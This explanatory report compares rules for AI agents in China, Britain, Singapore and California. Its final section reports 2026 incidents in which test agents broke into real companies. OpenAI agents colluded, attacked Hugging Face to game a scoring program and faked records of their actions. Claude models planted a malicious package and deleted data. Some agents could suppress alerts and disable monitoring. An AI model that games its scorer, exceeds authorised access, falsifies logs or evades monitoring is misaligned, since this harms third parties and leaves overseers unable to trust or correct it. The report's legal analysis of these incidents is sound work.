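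The Opinions will still influence some organisations. Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer cited in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, thinks the Opinions are aimed at government bodies, state-owned enterprises and large platforms. A state hospital, for example, is unlikely to ignore three central authorities, even without the threat of a fine.

Existing laws also apply to agents. Meng lists statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, as well as rules that make some providers file their algorithms. But these laws leave it unclear who is responsible when an agent orders goods or trades by mistake. According to Meng, some providers have resolved this in their own favour, with terms that treat everything the agent does as the user's act. Courts may not always accept these terms, because the Supreme People's Court's September opinion generally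 makes the party at fault liable.

China has also restricted who can own a company that develops agents. China Policy notes that about two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent. The office issued a binding order for the parties to undo the deal.

### Companion services and the July shutdowns

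A measure on humanlike AI services, separate from the Opinions, took effect on 15 July. Some accounts wrongly give that date for the Opinions, and *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) also places the agent rules in July.

That measure is binding. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it covers services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistant, education and research tools that do not provide such interaction. Before launch, a provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Before listing an app, app stores must check that its provider has completed the assessment and sent the report.

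Most of the other duties concern the social effects of these services. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and may not encourage emotional dependence. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them that they are talking to a machine. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, cited in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), suggests why officials were worried, as more than 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI and not to real people.

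Two of China's most popular AI apps responded by withdrawing features. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen would disable user-made agents on 10 July and its remaining agent services on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao would disable its whole agent feature on 15 July. Xinhua reported that Tencent's Yuanbao had also announced a suspension.

Many of these "agents" were chatbots with a name and a fixed personality. Users could create a tutor, a work assistant, a role-play character or a companion. The measure did not apply to a tutor without emotional interaction, so the companies removed more than the law required. One likely reason is that a company cannot easily predict which of its users' chatbots will become companions, and would have to assess the feature as a whole.

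The measure may not have been the only cause. Doubao told users that the reason was "product function adjustments". *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes the internet commentator Liu Dingding, who thought the companies wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. But the dates make it very likely that the measure played some part.

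The fines are too small to explain the shutdowns. Serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores can remove the app. Either would cost a company like ByteDance far more than a fine. California's suspension of Cruise had a similar effect.

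### Identity codes

On 26 June 2026, China published the GB/Z 185-2026 series, seven technical documents on how agents should connect with each other. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that the series is meant to create a single identity management system for all agents.

The industry ministry explains the procedure in *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"* (2026). A registration service first verifies the agent. It then opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code, and issues digital credentials. Before two agents work together, each must authenticate the other. The service can later suspend or revoke an agent's identity.

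Revoking an agent's code could become a powerful sanction if banks and shops refused agents without a valid one. The agent could then no longer do business with them, even if its program kept running. But it could still do damage on its user's own computer, where nobody asks for a code. Like the signal a drone broadcasts under Remote ID, the code helps an injured person only if it leads to someone responsible.

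The documents are guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, says that the standards authority plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Foreign developers would then probably need Chinese codes to sell agents in China.

The Opinions also encouraged companies to regulate themselves, and 20 organisations launched a pact to do so on 4 November. According to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), a research institute under the industry ministry led the group, which includes Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The pact's eight measures cover trust, security and user protection, as well as faster use of agents in industry.

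### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, is hard to fit into a system of filings and registered providers. Meng points out that its developer may not be the company that provides the underlying model, and that employees may install such agents without telling their employer. The agent may then read files and passwords that the user never meant to share.

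In March 2026, Chinese authorities reportedly warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Private individuals could still use the program. A Chinese standards committee has also published security guidelines for people who deploy agents. Morrison Foerster describes these guidelines as practical guidance rather than binding regulation.

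It is sensible to address this rule to employers. The state cannot easily find everyone who downloads a free program, but a bank controls its own computers and can discipline employees who ignore the rule.

### Britain applies existing law

Britain has no statute on software agents. Four regulators apply the laws they already enforce: the CMA for competition and consumer protection, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator, and Ofcom for communications. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published a joint paper on agents in March 2026.

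Suppose a personal agent reads its user's email to find out when contracts end, switches the user to a cheaper broadband provider and recommends an investment fund for the savings. Data protection law covers reading the email, and Ofcom has rules on switching broadband. If the agent misleads the user about prices, the CMA can act. Advising people on investments is a regulated activity, so the company behind the agent would generally need the FCA's authorisation before offering the recommendation. Offering it without the required authorisation would be a crime.

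British law can therefore require prior approval for one of an agent's functions and none for the others. The advantage is that an agent cannot escape financial regulation by being a new kind of product. But a small developer has to work out which of four regulators' rules apply, and a user who loses money may not know where to complain.

On 16 November 2026, the four regulators wrote to ministers about personal agents. A joint letter makes sense because a single instruction from a user can involve all four regulators. The letter does not change the law. Regulators can explain how their existing powers apply to agents, but only Parliament can widen those powers.

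Parliament has relaxed a rule Britain inherited from the EU that restricts significant decisions made solely by machine. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make more of these decisions if they do not use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The person affected therefore has to object before anybody looks at the case.

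### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, almost four months before China's Opinions. Compliance with the framework is voluntary, though companies that use agents remain subject to Singapore's laws. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts the framework's "bottom-up approach" with China's top-down one.

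The framework advises organisations that deploy agents to assess the risks beforehand and limit what an agent can access, to make particular people accountable for it, to test and monitor it, and to tell users what it can do. A person should approve significant steps, such as irreversible actions, before the agent takes them. Each agent should have an identity that links it to a responsible person or organisation.

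This advice is more practical than the three categories in China's Opinions, because an engineer can identify an agent's irreversible functions and require confirmation before they run.

The weakness of voluntary advice is that the companies most likely to follow it are the careful ones, which need it least. It may still have some legal force, because if someone sues a careless company, a court could treat an official framework as evidence of what reasonable care looks like.

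### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California's law deals with how software affects workers. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that a company system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, although Amazon said supervisors could override it. A worker who fell behind because of an injury or a broken scanner may have nobody to explain this to.

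State Senator Jerry McNerney first got the No Robo Bosses Act through the legislature in 2025, with the support of trade unions. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the system's output along with other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. Employers would also have had to tell workers about the systems they used.

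The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill, arguing that it was too broad, would be expensive to comply with and duplicated other rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the notice requirements would apply to businesses using even the most innocuous tools. McNerney tried again, and the Act became law in autumn 2026. It bars employers in California from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers.

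The business groups were right about the notices, since telling workers about every scheduling program would create a lot of paperwork and protect few people. Their case against the central rule is much weaker. Dismissals are rare compared with the thousands of routine decisions an agent might make in a day, so human review adds little to an employer's costs. A dismissed worker, however, may lose a home or health insurance.

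An employer might get around the word "alone" by having a manager give token approval, as with "solely" in European data protection law. The 2025 bill dealt with this by requiring the reviewer to consider other evidence, which would also leave a record that a court could check.

The Act protects people from being dismissed by software, but it does not stop a human manager from dismissing them because agents can do their jobs.

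### The rules compared

| Rules | Who is bound | Before launch | What identifies the agent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: Opinions on agents | Nobody directly; regulators are to carry them out | Filing and testing in sensitive sectors, under other laws | Voluntary identity codes, which may become mandatory | None in the Opinions |
| China: humanlike services | Providers and app stores | Safety assessment and a report to the regulator | Notice to users that the service is AI | Up to 200,000 yuan; suspension of the service |
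| Britain | Companies already subject to consumer, data, financial or communications law | Usually nothing; authorisation for regulated financial services | No general requirement | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover under consumer law |
| Singapore | Nobody; the framework is voluntary | Recommended risk assessment and tests | Recommended identity linked to a responsible party | None in the framework |
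| California | Employers | No approval | No requirement | $500 per violation in the vetoed 2025 bill |

If a delivery company's agent dismisses an employed driver after three late deliveries and nobody reviews the decision, the company has broken the law in California. In Britain, data protection law allows this if the company tells the driver and provides a human review on request, though the driver may still be able to claim unfair dismissal. In Singapore, the company has ignored official advice about human approval.

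China's Opinions would not help the driver much, because they promise the final say to the agent's user, here the delivery company. China's personal information law would help more, because it is binding and, as Meng notes, gives people a right to refuse automated decisions.

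## Agents that broke out of tests, and the official response, July to December 2026

Most rules on agents are written for agents that someone has already put into use. In the summer of 2026, however, agents caused harm while their developers were still testing them. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July, and by the end of September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar accidents.

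### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI accepted that figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Those agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. METR gives examples of agents that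 recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and says it found out from Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, data or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

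METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of whether OpenAI was careless. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), notes that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says that any important removals are explicitly noted. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about editing and redaction.

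In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. Greenblatt describes the fakes as tests that were easy to notice, and the investigators did not see agents alter the original records. But laws that rely on logs, such as the EU's logging duty and Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, are useful only if the logs are accurate, so developers will have to store them where an agent cannot change them.

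### Break-ins by Claude, Gemini and a Meta model

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

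Anthropic assessed the cases in September. They involved four models in seven test runs, and the same outside partner had built every test. According to the test instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

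In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. That makes these incidents quite different from the attack on Hugging Face, though this is Anthropic's own judgement. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate independently.

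Keeping tests off the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

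### Harm before any sale

A legal duty that begins when a company sells or deploys an agent does not cover an accident in the laboratory. The EU's AI Act explicitly exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests.

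The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. That definition describes a planned trial. OpenAI had planned a simulation, so its test does not seem to fit the definition, even though Hugging Face is a real company.

The European Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Including "development" would have little effect if everything before a sale were exempt. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later versions that a developer builds from the same large training run as the same model. If OpenAI was testing a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission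 could argue that the exempt period had ended, though this argument would not work for an entirely new model.

The Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot penalise it for events in July. OpenAI would find it harder to object to an investigation of how it tests its models now.

### Hacking without intent

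The CFAA applies to computer break-ins whether or not anyone has sold the program that carried them out. OpenAI's own systems ran the agents, so the argument about "access" that protected Perplexity probably would not help OpenAI. But the Act punishes intentional access without authorisation, and OpenAI apparently did not know the attack was happening.

Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from the intended victim to the actual one, as when someone shoots at one person and hits another. That rule does not fit here because OpenAI intended its agents to attack practice targets it had permission to attack, so there was no unlawful intent to transfer.

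If 700 employees had knowingly joined the same attack, prosecutors could have charged them, and perhaps the company too. The agents' written reasoning resembles evidence of intent, but a court cannot convict an agent. The law also does not clearly treat what a program recognised as its developer's knowledge.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the developer had been warned. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, so it matters whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. Carelessness alone is not enough for a conviction under the CFAA, though it may be enough for Hugging Face to sue for negligence.

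### SB 53 and the size of the harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers development. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish safety frameworks that cover their own use of their models, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow those frameworks. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

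The law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither.

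A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. But Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scoring program, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not have to report the attack.

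Legislators had good reason to keep minor software faults out of a law about disasters, but an attack by hundreds of agents that nobody at the company noticed is a useful warning even if it does little damage. American carmakers must report some crashes that damage only the car, which helps regulators find a fault before it kills someone.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under two broad, older laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its nuisance law lets officials act against dangers to the public. Bonta argued that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and institutions as well as individuals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

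In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office rejects the idea of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

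California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, calculated by counting brochures and other communications separately.

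The claim about misleading the public looks stronger than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its records, whatever stage the models had reached. Nuisance law works best against a persistent danger, such as lead paint in homes, for which California courts have held manufacturers responsible. OpenAI says it has since isolated its test environments better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Bonta answers that the company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

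OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The accidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support him on the technical problem, but they do not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own tests, which is a large part of what California has to prove.

Other states have gone less far, demanding information rather than damages. On 4 August, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told the company to keep all evidence about the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says the coalition believes OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Privacy law might suit the case well,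 since the agents reached customers' datasets.

### The FTC and the European Commission

The FTC is investigating AI companies under its power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed the investigation, which began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

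The FTC can call a practice unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Hugging Face's customers could not have avoided the attack. But testing hacking ability has a benefit, partly because it helps developers find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. The FTC would have to show that safer tests were practical. Even if it won, it generally could not fine a company for a first violation of this law. It would normally seek an order and could then ask for fines if the company violated the order.

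The European Commission could impose fines sooner if the AI Act applies. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would probably force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption.

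### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's office announced the Secure AI Development Act along with the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would establish a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. It addresses the problem more directly than most AI laws because it covers where developers test a model as well as whether the model passes. Its value would depend on how early in development the requirement applied, since a secure environment used only for final tests would not have contained agents that escaped in an earlier experiment.

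Warner's bill would set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, modeled on aviation's. American pilots report mistakes voluntarily in return for some protection from penalties, but aircraft operators must also notify the government of accidents. The bill appears to copy the voluntary reporting but not the mandatory notification. If OpenAI really disclosed 27 incidents out of more than 80, a voluntary system would probably miss many of the incidents regulators most need to know about.

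Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September to protect the networks that agents enter. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards, guidelines and best practices for finding agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and shutting them off, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). The sponsors worry that employees or outside suppliers may bring agents into hospitals and utilities without telling anyone.

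Gottheimer exaggerated when he said the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", because standards and best practices don't by themselves require anyone to get a licence. They could help a hospital list the agents its staff have installed, but would help less against agents like OpenAI's, which entered Hugging Face with stolen credentials and had no reason to present their own. Better monitoring might still have let Hugging Face cut those agents off earlier.

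Neither bill had become law by early December, and both face the same January deadline as the AI AGENT Act. The US president issued an executive order on AI-enabled hacking in June, before the attack. Such an order directs federal agencies, but it cannot by itself create a crime or give a victim a new right to sue.

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is better than the gaps in particular statutes suggest. Within about four months of the attack, California had sued and the FTC had issued subpoenas, both under existing law. Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim, and California's AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense. Four developers have now had similar accidents, so any of them will find it hard to argue in court that the next one was unforeseeable.

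New duties might also discourage useful tests, or slow American developers while foreign ones continue. Lawler wants new standards but opposes a pause because "we do not get safer AI. We get someone else's AI". That is a serious objection to stopping development, but a much weaker one to a rule that companies must disconnect hacking tests from the internet, a precaution OpenAI and Anthropic thought they had already taken.

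Existing law works only after someone discovers the harm. OpenAI learned of its attack from the victim, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. A company is also harder to sue for misleading statements if it promises less about its safety. SB 53 partly prevents this by making large developers publish a safety framework that the state can hold them to.

American authorities also lack a quick way to stop unsafe tests. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident in San Francisco. OpenAI needed no permit to test its agents, so the state had to ask a judge for an order, which it did four months after the attack.
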